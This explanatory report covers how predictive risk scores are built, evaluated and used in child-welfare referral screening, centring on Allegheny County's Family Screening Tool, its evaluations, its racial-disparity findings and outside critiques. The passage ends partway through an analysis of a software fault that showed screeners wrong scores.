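# Machine-learning risk scores and case notes in children's social care triage, and who makes the final decision

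## How referrals are triaged and what a risk score adds

Children's social care is the set of public services that protect and support children, known in the United States as child welfare or child protective services. It usually begins with a referral, a report of concern about a child from a teacher, police officer, doctor, relative or neighbour. Staff then decide whether to investigate, offer support or take no further action. They make this first decision, called triage or screening, quickly and often before anyone has met the child, using the caller's report and public records about the family.

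Over the past decade, some agencies have used a predictive risk model to inform that decision. The model is a statistical formula, fitted to past records, that estimates the chance of a later event for a child, such as removal from home into foster care. Staff see the estimate as a risk score, often a number from 1 to 20. Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used one such model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, since the summer of 2016. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2021) took this tool as their starting point in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*.

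Much of the interest in such tools comes from the volume of referrals. English councils recorded 632,800 referrals in the year to March 2025, according to the Department for Education's annual national statistics, *Children in need*. American agencies received 4.365 million in the federal fiscal year 2024, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a blog's commentary on the newest report in the Children's Bureau's annual federal series, *Child Maltreatment*.

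### From first contact to enquiry in England

Suppose a teacher notices a bruise on a seven-year-old's arm, and the child mentions that their mother's new partner moved in a month ago. The teacher rings the local council.

At this point the call is only a "contact". Every English area has a "front door", a team that sorts contacts and passes families on to the right service. Under Solihull Children's Services' written procedure, *Contacts and Referrals*, a duty worker checks the electronic records for an existing file on the child or family. A supervisor or manager with a social work qualification then decides whether the contact becomes a referral. Under Cumberland Children's Services' *Allocation of Work and Transfer Between Teams*, staff answer every contact within one working day, and a social worker or early help officer further screens those that go forward. Wigan Council alone recorded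 17,401 contacts in 2024–25. The member of the public who requested that figure said, based on other councils' data, that there are usually between five and ten contacts for every referral.

Once the council accepts the referral, a social worker has one working day to acknowledge it and decide what kind of response it needs. Procedures Online's *First Assessment Service Timescale Document* quotes this limit from an edition of the national statutory guidance, *Working Together to Safeguard Children*, that predates the 2026 revision. The likely next step for the bruised child is an assessment, in which a practitioner sees the child and the family and judges whether the child is "in need" under section 17 of the Children Act 1989. Councils usually finish the assessment within 45 working days of the referral, and the median in 2025 was 33 days.

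In more serious cases, where staff suspect actual or likely significant harm, section 47 of the same Act requires the council to investigate. Social workers, police and health staff hold a strategy discussion, carry out the enquiry and, if the concern stands, call a child protection conference. In Wokingham, the conference should meet within 15 days of the strategy discussion (Wokingham Children's Services, *Assessment Process*). A conference can put the child on a protection plan. About 49,400 children were on one in March 2025, out of 402,400 whom councils classed as in need.

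The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 changes who makes these decisions by requiring every area to set up a multi-agency child protection team, as the Department for Education's *Improving help and child protection* (2026) explains. Under the department's *Families First Partnership (FFP) Programme Guide* (2026), these teams of social workers, police, health and education staff should be leading section 47 enquiries and chairing the conferences by March 2027. The front door stays separate, with staff skilled in triage.

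National figures give a rough idea of how well triage works. In 2025 councils closed 6.5% of referrals without an assessment. They assessed a further 30.8%, nearly 195,000 referrals, and found the child not in need, the highest share since the series began. Each of those referrals took up a practitioner's time and put a family through an assessment. They should not all be counted as mistakes, because a bruise may need looking into even if it turns out to have come from a fall from a bicycle.

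### Hotline screening in the United States

An American teacher with the same worry calls a state or county hotline. A call worker takes down the allegation, looks up the family and decides whether to screen the referral in or out. Staff usually screen out a referral that contains no allegation of abuse or neglect, gives too little information to act on, or belongs with another agency, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2022*. A screened-in referral becomes a "report" in the federal data, and the agency assigns it either to an investigation or to an "alternative response", a less adversarial look at what the family needs. Deadlines for the first visit vary by state and generally depend on how urgent the danger looks.

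In fiscal 2024 American staff screened in 47.1% of referrals, which gave 2,058,720 reports, and turned away the rest. In England the share turned away was 6.5%, but the two percentages measure different things because much of the English sorting happens at the contact stage, before referral. The Department for Education notes that councils increasingly steer families to other services at that point, so most families who are referred have already met the threshold for an assessment. An American hotline call is therefore closer to an English contact than to an English referral. Agencies cannot simply move a tool built for one stage to the other, because the mix of cases differs.

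Professionals make most referrals in both England and the United States. In England, police made 28% of referrals in 2025 and schools made 21%. Child Trends' *Referrals to Child Welfare Agencies for Child Maltreatment Continue to Rise* reports that professionals made over 70% of the referrals that US staff screened in during 2023.

### What the notes hold and what the records hold

The person deciding has two kinds of information, case notes and administrative data. Case notes are the free text that staff write about a family, including the account of the current referral. For the bruised child, they would include the teacher's description of the mark, the child's own words, and the new partner. They would also identify the caller and perhaps record how sure the caller sounded. Administrative data are the structured records that public bodies keep, such as past referrals and how they ended,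 earlier placements in care, and benefit claims. The Department for Education's *Children in need census 2026 to 2027 guide* sets out the fields that councils in England must return each year, which include the referral's date and source, a code for the child's primary need, and the reason for closing the case. Such fields can record that somebody referred the child two years ago and that the council closed the case after assessment, but not the tone of the conversation at the school gate.

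Most risk models use administrative data, sometimes with a few coded details of the present call. Such a model would give the seven-year-old the same score with or without the new partner, unless a database had recorded the change. But it would take account of every recorded referral on every adult in the household, which a busy call worker may only skim. Staff can usually look up this history themselves, so the score mainly adds a consistent way of weighing it.

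Some evidence suggests that staff weigh information unevenly. Tupper, Broad and colleagues (2017), in *Decision-Making in Children's Social Care*, analysed 123,131 episodes of care for about 49,000 children referred to three English councils between 2010 and 2014. They estimated how strongly each factor was associated with a decision to take a referral further, holding the other recorded factors constant. Weekend referrals were less likely to be taken further in all three councils; in one, a Saturday referral was 7 percentage points less likely to be taken further than a Monday one. Written referrals were less likely to be taken further than those made by phone or in person. Heavier team caseloads were associated with fewer referrals being taken further in two councils and more in the third.

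These are correlations, and the researchers treated them cautiously. Referrers may phone about serious concerns and email about lesser ones, in which case staff are right to treat the two differently. The finding most relevant to risk scores is about family history. In the one council that could supply the data, children whose parents had a record of domestic violence, alcoholism or drug use were 8 percentage points less likely to move from referral to further action, yet more likely to become serious cases later. Tupper and colleagues suggested that staff may get used to a troubled family and judge each new concern against its past, or that other agencies were already helping. If the first explanation is right, a score built on recorded history could flag risks that staff overlook.

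The same study also searched social workers' free text from one council. The terms "forced marriage" and "genital mutilation" were strongly associated with further action, while "accidental" and "at ease" were associated with closing the referral. Social workers wrote this text as part of their assessments, so the words may partly reflect a judgement they had already made.

### How a model turns past records into a score

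Developers build a predictive risk model from old referrals, often several years' worth. For each one, they collect what the databases held on the day it arrived, such as the number of earlier referrals, the children's ages and any previous placement. They also record whether a particular event followed within a set period. A fitting procedure then searches for the combination of the collected data that best predicts that event. The developers test the predictions on old referrals they held back, because a model can match the records it was fitted to and still do badly on new ones. When a new referral comes in, the software looks up the same information for that family and estimates the probability of that event.

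The event column is difficult to fill. Staff want to know whether somebody will harm the child, but no database records that, because much abuse never comes to light and some that does is never proved. Developers therefore choose a proxy outcome, a recorded event that stands in for harm, commonly another referral to the hotline or removal from home. Both depend on what people do, since somebody has to notice and call for there to be another referral, and an agency and usually a court have to act to remove a child. A family that nobody investigates is unlikely to reach removal, however badly the child is being treated.

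In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) worked out in detail another way that past decisions distort the proxy. X is everything recorded about a referral, T is the past decision (1 if staff screened it in, 0 if they screened it out), and Y is the outcome (1 if a new referral followed within six months). The standard method estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome for referrals with those records under whatever mixture of decisions staff made at the time. A screener instead needs E[Y⁰ | X], the risk if nobody investigates.

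A model's risk score can be far below the risk of closing a case, as an invented example shows. Take 100 referrals with identical records. Suppose that 40% of such families are referred again if nobody investigates, but only 10% if somebody does, because the visit leads to help. Past screeners investigated 80 of the 100. Eight of those families are referred again, as are eight of the other 20, making 16 in all. A model fitted to these records gives a risk of 16%. A screener who reads this as the risk of closing the case underestimates that risk by 24 percentage points, and the error is largest for the families whom investigation helps most.

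Coston and colleagues propose fitting the model only to referrals that staff screened out, so that it estimates E[Y | X, T = 0]. For testing they use a "doubly robust" method, which combines a model of the outcome with a model of the past decisions and gives a sound answer if either model is correct. Both steps rely on the untestable assumption that X contains everything that influenced both the screening decision and the outcome. Coston and colleagues think this may be reasonable here, because the recorded variables capture most of what call screeners use. The most obvious way it could fail is if the case notes contain relevant information that X lacks. If screeners closed those 20 referrals because the notes described a grandmother who had moved in to help, the 20 families were safer than the other 80 for a reason missing from X, and their outcomes understate the risk to the other 80.

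To turn the probability into a score from 1 to 20, developers usually sort past referrals by predicted probability and divide the list into 20 equal bands, each holding 5% of the referrals. A new referral gets the number of the band its probability falls into. A score of 20 therefore means that the child's estimated risk would rank among the highest 5% of past referrals. The predicted event may still be unlikely, and the risk is not necessarily twice that of a score of 10.

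### Precision, recall and AUC

How worrying a high score is depends on the base rate, the share of all referred children for whom the predicted event happens. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 referred children later enter foster care, a base rate of 2%. A model flags 12 of those 20 and 15% of the other 980, which is 147 children.

| | Later removed | Not removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 147 | 159 |
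| Not flagged | 8 | 833 | 841 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of children entering care whom the model flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged children who enter care, here 12 of 159, or 7.5%. The 147 flagged children who stay at home are false positives, and the eight children who enter care without a flag are false negatives.

A precision of 1 in 13 is too low for some purposes, but the flag still carries information. A flagged child in this example has nearly four times the average risk, and an unflagged child has about half the average risk (8 in 841). Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how informative the flag is, because the model is right about 845 of the 1,000 children, while a rule that flagged nobody would be right about 980.

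Developers can raise the cut-off to increase precision, but this lowers recall. Suppose the 50 children with the highest possible score, 20, include eight of the 20 removals. If the model flags only those 50, precision rises to 16% and recall falls to 40%. The other 42 children it flags never enter care.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarises how well a model ranks children across every possible cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen child with the event scores higher than a randomly chosen child without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The example has 20 × 980 = 19,600 such pairs. If the model outputs only flag or no flag, the removed child ranks higher in 12 × 833 = 9,996 pairs, lower in 8 × 147 = 1,176, and ties in the remaining 8,428, which count as half. That gives 14,210 out of 19,600, an AUC of 0.725. A score with 20 levels would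 break most of the ties and usually give a somewhat higher AUC.

AUC does not reflect the base rate. Suppose a service where 200 of every 1,000 children are later removed uses the same model, with the same recall and the same 15% rate of false alarms. The model now flags 120 of the 200 and 120 of the other 800, so its precision is 50%, while its AUC is still 0.725. An AUC quoted without the base rate therefore doesn't give a worker enough information to interpret a flag.

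When staff see a probability, the model's calibration also matters. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the children to whom it gives a 10% chance have the event. A model can rank children well and still be badly calibrated, for instance if every probability is twice what it should be.

All these measures compare the score with the proxy outcome. Cheng and colleagues define a false positive as most people would, as a child who is truly at low risk but whom the classifier labels high risk. The 147 false positives in the table are children who were labelled high risk but did not have the proxy outcome. Some were never in danger, but others may have suffered harm that nobody discovered, or may have stayed at home because a social worker's help worked.

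### Three roles for a score

An agency that has a model must still decide what its staff do with the output, and that decision affects families as much as the model's accuracy does.

The score may be information that staff consult. The call worker reads the notes on the bruised child, sees a score of 17, and decides how much weight to give it. Ignoring the score triggers no further action.

The score may set a default that staff must override. The software proposes an investigation for every child above a cut-off, and a worker who disagrees has to record a reason or ask a supervisor. In the example, it would propose 159 investigations, and staff would have to reject 147 of them to investigate only the children who later enter care. Each override takes effort and leaves the worker open to blame if things go wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking,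 also discourages overrides.

The score may instead be used as a rule for ranking children or allocating places. If a service has 159 places and gives them to the 159 children with the highest scores, the eight unflagged children get no place, however alarming their notes are, unless someone has the power to make exceptions.

An agency's official description may not show how a risk score is used in practice. Once managers start asking why a worker closed a case with a score of 19, a score meant as advice has become close to a default.

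A risk score's role also has to fit the decision it informs. The state can impose a section 47 enquiry or an American investigation on a family, and either can end in the loss of a child. *Working together to safeguard children 2026* (Department for Education, 2026) summarises the revised statutory guidance, under which English councils now offer "family help", combining targeted early help with section 17 services. The Department's programme guide tells practitioners to seek consent for assessments and plans. A false positive that leads to an unneeded offer of help wastes a worker's time and may cause offence. One that leads to an investigation can frighten a child and discourage parents from asking for help again. A cut-off that is tolerable for offers of help may therefore be far too low for investigations.

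Coston and colleagues draw a related distinction between tools that find the riskiest cases and tools that find the cases where intervention would change the most. They argue that hotline screening should look for the riskiest cases, since the agency must respond wherever a child may be in present or impending danger. An agency that uses the same score to allocate parenting support or a family worker's time is relying on an estimate of danger when it needs to estimate how much each family would benefit.

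## Allegheny County: a risk score beside the call notes

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has about 1.2 million residents and a child welfare hotline whose staff make more than 80 screening decisions a day. Before August 2016, they worked without a risk tool. They could look up a family in the county's Data Warehouse, which links child welfare records with those of the jail, the courts and other public services, but they had little guidance on how to weigh what they found. In a 2024 summary of research, the county's Department of Human Services says that screeners in those years investigated almost half of the lowest-risk referrals and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. Those risk levels come from the model, so the figures measure how often staff would have disagreed with it, and only indirectly how often staff were wrong.

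The county responded to this inconsistency with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Rhema Vaithianathan, a health economist at Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand, led the team that built it. The team included Emily Putnam-Hornstein, now a professor of social work at the University of North Carolina.

### Reports the law leaves open

Pennsylvania sorts every report into one of two legal classes before the county screens it. A child protective services (CPS) report alleges abuse as state law defines it, including physical and sexual abuse. The county must investigate every CPS report, often alongside the police, and the investigation can put a perpetrator's name on ChildLine, the state register. A general protective services (GPS) report concerns a child at risk of harm for other reasons, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. The county may investigate a GPS report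 or close it without a visit. The software scores both classes, but the score can influence screening only for GPS reports.

The score might therefore play no part in the case of the seven-year-old with the bruised arm, because the law requires an investigation if state staff read the teacher's account as an allegation of physical abuse. The score matters for reports of a filthy kitchen or a mother who has started using drugs again. These make up about four in five of the county's referrals and are not obviously milder than the abuse allegations. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) used county records up to September 2019 and found that 5.4% of GPS referrals and 5.3% of CPS referrals were followed by a child's removal within three months.

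### What goes into the score

The first version, in use until November 2018, combined two models. One estimated the chance that a court would order the child's removal within two years. The other estimated the chance that a child whom staff had screened out would be referred again within two years. Staff saw the highest score that either model gave any child on the referral.

Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, explain why the second version dropped the re-referral model. The model often gave high scores to families in custody disputes, where people ring repeatedly about the same quarrel, and screeners did not think these cases needed investigating. Black children are also most over-represented at the referral stage, so a model that predicts referrals reproduces that imbalance.

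The change also altered what the score estimates. The re-referral model was fitted to children whose cases staff had closed, so it estimated something close to what Coston and colleagues think a screener needs, the risk if nobody investigates. The remaining model was fitted only to referrals that staff investigated. In the earlier notation, it estimates E[Y | X, T = 1], the chance that a child will be removed if the county investigates. A screener who reads a score of 6 as "safe to close" is therefore drawing a conclusion that the model was not fitted to support.

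To build version 2, the developers took 82,211 records, each of one child on one referral, from April 2010 to July 2014. Staff had screened in 45,801 of them. The developers fitted the model to 70% of these and tested it on the rest. They began with 451 candidate variables and used LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and so discards variables that add little. It kept 126, among them:

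- the ages of the children and the number of recent referrals, case openings and placements;
- months that a parent or alleged perpetrator had spent in the county jail, and time on juvenile probation;
- whether each adult had ever used public behavioural health services, which cover mental health and addiction;
- details from the birth record, such as the mother's age, education and marital status, whether she smoked, and whether Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the delivery;
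- the category of the current allegation, which version 1 had ignored.

Race is not one of the variables. Adding the allegation brought the score closer to the call notes, since screeners had always given great weight to what the caller alleged. But the score includes the allegation only as a category, so "inadequate home" counts the same whether the caller described a broken boiler or a floor covered in needles.

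On the test records, the model's AUC was 0.76 overall, 0.77 for non-Black children and 0.74 for Black children. Two more complex methods did no better, and the developers preferred a list of weights that they could check. They also admitted that the AUC they had published for version 1, about 0.77 to 0.78, was too high because some children in the fitting data had siblings in the test data.

The high-risk flag would have covered 23.8% of the test referrals. A child was placed in care within two years in 47.6% of the flagged referrals (the flag's precision), and the flag caught 53.7% of all the referrals that led to placement (its recall). These figures imply a base rate of about 21%, so the estimated chance of placement was slightly more than twice as high for a flagged referral as for the average test referral. Even so, more than half of the flagged referrals did not lead to placement. All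 these percentages describe families whom staff had already chosen to investigate. They do not measure how the model performs on families whom staff turned away, although the family in every new GPS call gets a score.

### What staff see

The screener takes the call, checks the names against the Data Warehouse, adds other members of the household and then runs the tool. In most cases the tool shows the highest score of any child on the referral, a number from 1 to 20, on a bar shaded from green to red. The screener makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides.

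For the highest and lowest scores, the software shows a label instead of the number. Under the rules the county described in 2024, a score of 18 to 20 with at least one child under 16 is labeled "High-Risk Protocol", and the software sets the decision to screen in. A supervisor must override that setting to close the case, and the version 2 rules required a written reason. A score of 12 or below, when every child is at least seven, is labeled "Low-Risk Protocol", and the software sets the decision to screen out. Staff can screen in such a referral without a supervisor's approval, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, so closing a high-risk case takes more effort than opening a low-risk one.

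When the county introduced version 2, it expected the tool to label 24% of referrals high-risk and 4% low-risk. The low-risk rule at first covered only referrals that scored 10 or below and in which every child was at least 12, but the county has since widened it. The tool thus plays two of the three roles described earlier, giving staff information to consult for most families and setting a default for roughly the highest-scoring quarter.

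Once the county opens an investigation, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score. This stops a high score from influencing how an investigator judges a messy house, for example. It also reduces the risk that the model's predictions cause the removals they predict, because investigators who knew the score might remove more of the high-scoring children. The score can still affect removals indirectly, by influencing which families are investigated.

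### The two Stanford evaluations

The county hired Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University to measure the tool's effects. Their 2019 report, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared 31,190 children named in GPS reports from January 2015 to July 2016 with 33,966 from December 2016 to May 2018. It left out the four months in between, when an early rule let the software score a referral only if it could match a child to existing records. That rule excluded many newborns.

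A decision to screen in counted as accurate if the county took further action after investigating, or if somebody referred the child again within 60 days. A decision to screen out counted as accurate if nobody referred the child again in that time.

| Outcome | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children screened in | 48.2% | 46.2% | below 0.001 |
| Accurate screen-ins, all children | 42.9% | 46.6% | below 0.001 |
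| Accurate screen-ins, white children | 39.3% | 46.4% | below 0.001 |
| Accurate screen-ins, Black children | 47.3% | 47.5% | 0.81 |
| Accurate screen-outs, all children | 85.0% | 84.3% | 0.09 |

Screening decisions became slightly more accurate after the risk score was launched, almost entirely among white children. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince estimated about 24 more accurate screen-ins a month. In their model of the monthly trend, accuracy rose by 10 percentage points at the launch and then fell by about half a point a month. The 11 screeners who had handled enough calls before and after the launch were no more consistent with one another afterwards, though the numbers were too small to rule out a change.

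It is also hard to say how much of this the score caused. At the same time, the county lowered the age below which a child's household automatically received a home visit before screening, from seven to four. It also gave screeners, who had mainly gathered information for supervisors, a larger part in recommending decisions. For part of the period, a software fault displayed some wrong scores. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince therefore describe the effect of the tool "and associated policies".

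Their second evaluation compared about 31,000 children from the same early period with about 20,000 from late October 2019 to March 2021, and followed them for six months. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]*, a summary from September 2023, reports that the chance that staff would screen in a GPS referral rose by 2 percentage points. Staff investigated fewer low-scoring children and many more high-scoring ones. Among the children investigated, the chance that the county opened a case for services fell by 8 percentage points, or 20%.

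The county attributes that fall mainly to other changes in policy and practice, though it might look like evidence of worse targeting by the hotline or of investigators solving problems sooner. CPS reports offer a check on the tool's effect, because the county must investigate all of them whatever their score. Case openings after those reports fell by 18.4%. The GPS rate fell by 8 points, or 20%, which implies a starting rate of about 40%. If it had followed the CPS trend, it would have fallen by about 7.4 points, leaving little more than half a point for the tool to explain.

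The same check gives a more favorable result for the tool on re-referrals, which fell after GPS reports and rose after CPS reports. Removals within six months of an investigation also fell significantly among GPS children, while the fall among CPS children was smaller and not significant (p = 0.80). The county treats this as a sign that the tool contributed, but a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other do not establish that the groups differ. A direct test of the difference would be more informative. Most of the later period also overlapped with the Covid-19 pandemic, when children were out of teachers' sight. The evaluators adjusted for month and case mix, which can remove only part of that problem.

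### Racial gaps

More than half of the county's referrals involve a Black child, while 13.5% of its population is Black. The most heated question about the score has been whether it widens or narrows the racial gap at the screening stage.

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared 79,725 GPS referrals from before and after the launch, stopping in September 2019 to avoid the pandemic. They counted a referral as Black if it listed at least one Black child. They compared the gap between Black and white screen-in rates before and after August 2016 and attributed the change to the tool. This works only if nothing else changed the gap then, so they checked that the two rates had been moving in parallel beforehand. For removals, they also used CPS reports as a comparison group.

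| Outcome | Gap before | Reduction | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-in rate, all GPS referrals | 10.9 points | 3.3 points | Yes, at 1% |
| Screen-in rate, referrals with the same score | 6.4 points | 3.1 points | Yes, at 1% |
| Screen-in rate, scores 18 to 20 | 9.2 points | 6.0 points | Yes, at 1% |
| Removal within 3 months, GPS only | 3.7 points | 1.9 points | Yes, at 1% |
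| Removal within 3 months, against CPS trend | 3.5 points | 1.7 points | Only at 10% |

The evidence on screening is fairly strong. The removal result weakens when the analysis accounts for the CPS trend, and its 95% interval then just includes zero. The screening gap across all scores narrowed sharply in the first year and widened again later, but the reduction lasted among the highest scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the high-risk default produced much of the effect, and warn that a score without a default may have different effects.

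They also examined whether the narrower gap came at children's expense. They counted a false negative when staff screened out a referral and a child entered foster care within six months. Such cases fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of referrals for white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children. This is only partly reassuring, because the measure is based on removal, which the model also predicts, and no referral that staff screen in can count as a false negative. Sending more high-scoring referrals to investigation was therefore likely to lower the number whether or not children became safer.

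Two of the three researchers built the tool, continue to work with the county and have interests in a data consultancy. They disclose this, and it doesn't invalidate the analysis, but independent replication would be valuable. The raw figures from the first Stanford evaluation also show the screen-in gap shrinking, from 9.4 to 7.4 points. The second evaluation is weaker support than the county suggests. According to the county's own table, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that the gap had shrunk by 32% for investigations, 92% for case openings and 100% for removals, but only the figure for case openings was statistically significant.

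The county's 2024 summary also quotes an earlier draft by Rittenhouse and colleagues, in which the tool closed 83% of the screening gap among the highest-risk referrals. The published figure is 65%. Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) reported that an unpublished analysis by the developers had found no statistically significant effect on the gap in investigations. Estimates that vary this much probably depend heavily on the choice of years and method. Together, they support at most a modest narrowing.

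### Removal as a stand-in for harm

Allegheny County's model estimates the likelihood of a court-ordered removal, but the county's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as an estimate of "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years". Critics object to this substitution. Because removals depend on official decisions, a model fitted to them reflects what the agency tends to do as well as which children are in danger. If caseworkers had been quicker to remove children from poor or Black families than from other families in the same circumstances, the model would score poor and Black families higher, and measuring its accuracy against later removals would not reveal the error.

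Rittenhouse and colleagues cite evidence that this happens in Michigan, where economists found that calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. The economists traced at most 19% of that disparity to call screeners, so most of it came from the later decisions that produce the removal records.

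The developers responded to the objection by looking for an outcome outside the agency's control. Vaithianathan and colleagues linked the referral data to records from the children's hospital that treats most of the county's children, and tested whether children flagged as high-risk were more likely to come in with injuries afterwards. They reported the result as an odds ratio, where 1 means no difference between flagged and unflagged children. They included cancer as a placebo outcome, since abuse does not cause it and a sound risk score should not predict it.

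| Hospital visit after referral | All children | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide-related | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

Higher scores are associated with more harm to children, which is the best available answer to the claim that the score predicts only what the bureaucracy will do. Deaths and near-deaths also rose with the score, by about 0.07 per 1,000 children for each extra point, or roughly 1.4 per 1,000 between a score of 1 and a score of 20.

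In the hospital results, however, the link with abusive injury is weaker than the link with injuries in general, whereas a measure aimed at abuse should show the reverse. The link with abusive injury is also weakest for Black children, the group critics worry about most. The placebo works only for the sample as a whole, where the cancer result is not statistically significant. For non-Black children the odds ratio for cancer is 1.68, which is significant at the 5% level and slightly above the figure for abusive injury. The developers concluded that the tool identifies "children at risk of abuse-related injuries only", but their table does not support the "only". The score may partly track poverty and poor health, or how often a family uses that hospital.

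### Poverty, disability and what families may know

The warehouse holds records of people who use public services, so it includes addiction treatment that a parent gets through a county programme but usually not treatment at a private clinic. Bruce Noel, who oversaw the call screeners, told the Associated Press that the families in these records would get higher scores than white middle-class families with less involvement in public systems. Erin Dalton, the department's director, said the county was considering adding private insurance data to correct this.

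Version 2 stopped using records of welfare payments and food stamps. The developers' stated reason was that the format of the data had changed, though critics and supporters sometimes treat the removal as a concession to fairness. Version 2 also added whether Medicaid paid for the birth and kept neighbourhood poverty rates, so a family's income can still affect the score. Defenders can fairly answer that poverty is a cause of maltreatment as well as a correlate of it, as Rittenhouse and colleagues note from recent research. A model that ignored everything related to poverty would miss some children in real danger.

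*The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, is the most detailed outside criticism. It argues that seemingly technical choices are policy choices that the public never debated. For instance, giving a whole household the score of its highest-scoring child tends to raise the scores of large families. Some variables record whether a person was *ever* in the county jail or on juvenile probation, so a parent with such a record can never clear it. The audit also warns that behavioural health records could count against parents for having a psychiatric condition or seeking treatment for one, which disability law may forbid. The list of variables confirms that the model uses such records, but it does not show how much each one raises or lowers the score, because the county supplies the weights only on request.

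In early 2023, news emerged that civil rights lawyers at the US Justice Department were examining whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities. The examination was not a finding of discrimination, but it shifted the debate from research ethics to federal law.

The 2022 Associated Press investigation had focused on race. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University calculated that from August 2016 to May 2018 the tool marked 32.5% of Black children reported for neglect for a "mandatory" investigation, against 20.8% of white children. If the tool had made the decisions alone, at a comparable overall rate, it would have sent two-thirds of Black children to investigation and about half of all others. The county did not dispute the percentages. Dalton called the exercise a "hypothetical scenario", because staff can always overrule the tool and the researchers found that staff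 decisions had narrowed its racial gap.

This finding can be consistent with that of Rittenhouse and colleagues, who credit the tool with narrowing the gap that staff had produced, because the two studies made different comparisons. The Carnegie Mellon team compared staff using the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared them with staff before they had the tool. If both are right, staff and the score together treat Black and white families more evenly than either would alone, at least in Allegheny.

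Families cannot check any of this in their own case, because the county does not tell them their scores. Robin Frank, a lawyer who represents parents in Pittsburgh, recalled that a judge demanded one family's score and the county resisted, saying it did not want the number to influence the proceedings. Dalton also feared that publishing scores would deter people from seeking help. Keeping the score out of court is consistent with hiding it from investigators. The fear of deterring people is hard to reconcile with the county's assurances, since parents would be deterred only if using services could count against them.

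The county answers the broader charge that such models should not exist by arguing that the realistic alternative is another flawed tool or none. It cites a California comparison of a similar model with the questionnaire that workers at many American agencies fill in to rate a family's risk. Of the 7% of children whom the model ranked highest, 74.9% later entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group that the questionnaire ranked highest. This is good evidence that a model predicts removal better than a questionnaire does, but it doesn't settle whether removal is the right thing to predict. The county also commissioned an ethical review before the launch, and the reviewers approved the tool.

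### The tool in late 2026

The tool is still in use. The county's website describes it in the present tense, as a support for professional judgement. Rittenhouse and colleagues name version 3, introduced in July 2019, as the most recent model. If that is still the case, staff have used essentially the same formula for more than seven years, through a pandemic that changed who reports families and why.

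Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties (Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas) have introduced systems similar to Allegheny's. Oregon stopped using its own algorithm and California abandoned a plan for one, in both cases partly because of concerns about race.

In 2024 the Allegheny department planned a training module on how the tool works, after interviews in which screeners could not say which data went into the score. It also planned to give staff feedback on overrides that had helped or hurt, and to develop evaluations of the tool's actual impact, including its effect on child safety. It was considering replacing the single score with several scores for different outcomes.

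## Allegheny County: how call screeners handled wrong scores

For about two and a half years after its launch in August 2016, Allegheny County's software often showed staff a different score from the one the model would have produced with correct data. When a screener ran the tool, its live database queries sometimes returned zero where a family's record held a higher number, so a mother with four earlier referrals could be scored as if she had none. Screeners did not know about the fault, which lasted until February 2019, according to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022).

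### The fault as a natural experiment

Researchers could not ethically show staff wrong scores for real children, but the fault did so by accident. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test whether people notice when a machine is wrong. For each referral they had the score the screener saw (the shown score) and the score the model gives with the correct records (the recalculated score). If staff relied only on the shown score, they would investigate referrals with the same shown score equally often. If they also used other information, they would investigate more of those with a higher recalculated score.

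In this design, a score is wrong if it differs from the model's correct output, whether or not that output is a good guide to the child's safety.

The analysis compared August 2016 to December 2017 with the 19 months before the launch. De-Arteaga and her co-authors left out referrals that the law required the county to investigate, those about families already under investigation, and the few without a score, which left 11,802 referrals. In a later paper that shares the main title *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova repeated the analysis with statistical controls for the month, the screener and the type of allegation.

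In their count of 10,946 referrals after the launch, the score shown was too low in 53%, too high in 24% and exactly right in 22%. Most errors were small, but about one score in ten was off by more than five points. The fault affected the high-risk flag, then called a "mandatory screen-in", more seriously. The flag should have appeared on 2,849 referrals but was missing from 1,958 of them, and it appeared by mistake on 41 others.

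### Staff caught low scores better than high ones

Staff changed their decisions when the county introduced the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the overall share of referrals investigated stayed at around 45%, but among referrals whose recalculated score qualified for the flag, it rose from 58% to 71%. Fogliato and colleagues found a similar shift, from 65% to 77%, while the rate for all other referrals fell from 61% to 49%. They saw no such change between 2015 and early 2016, so an existing trend probably does not explain the shift.

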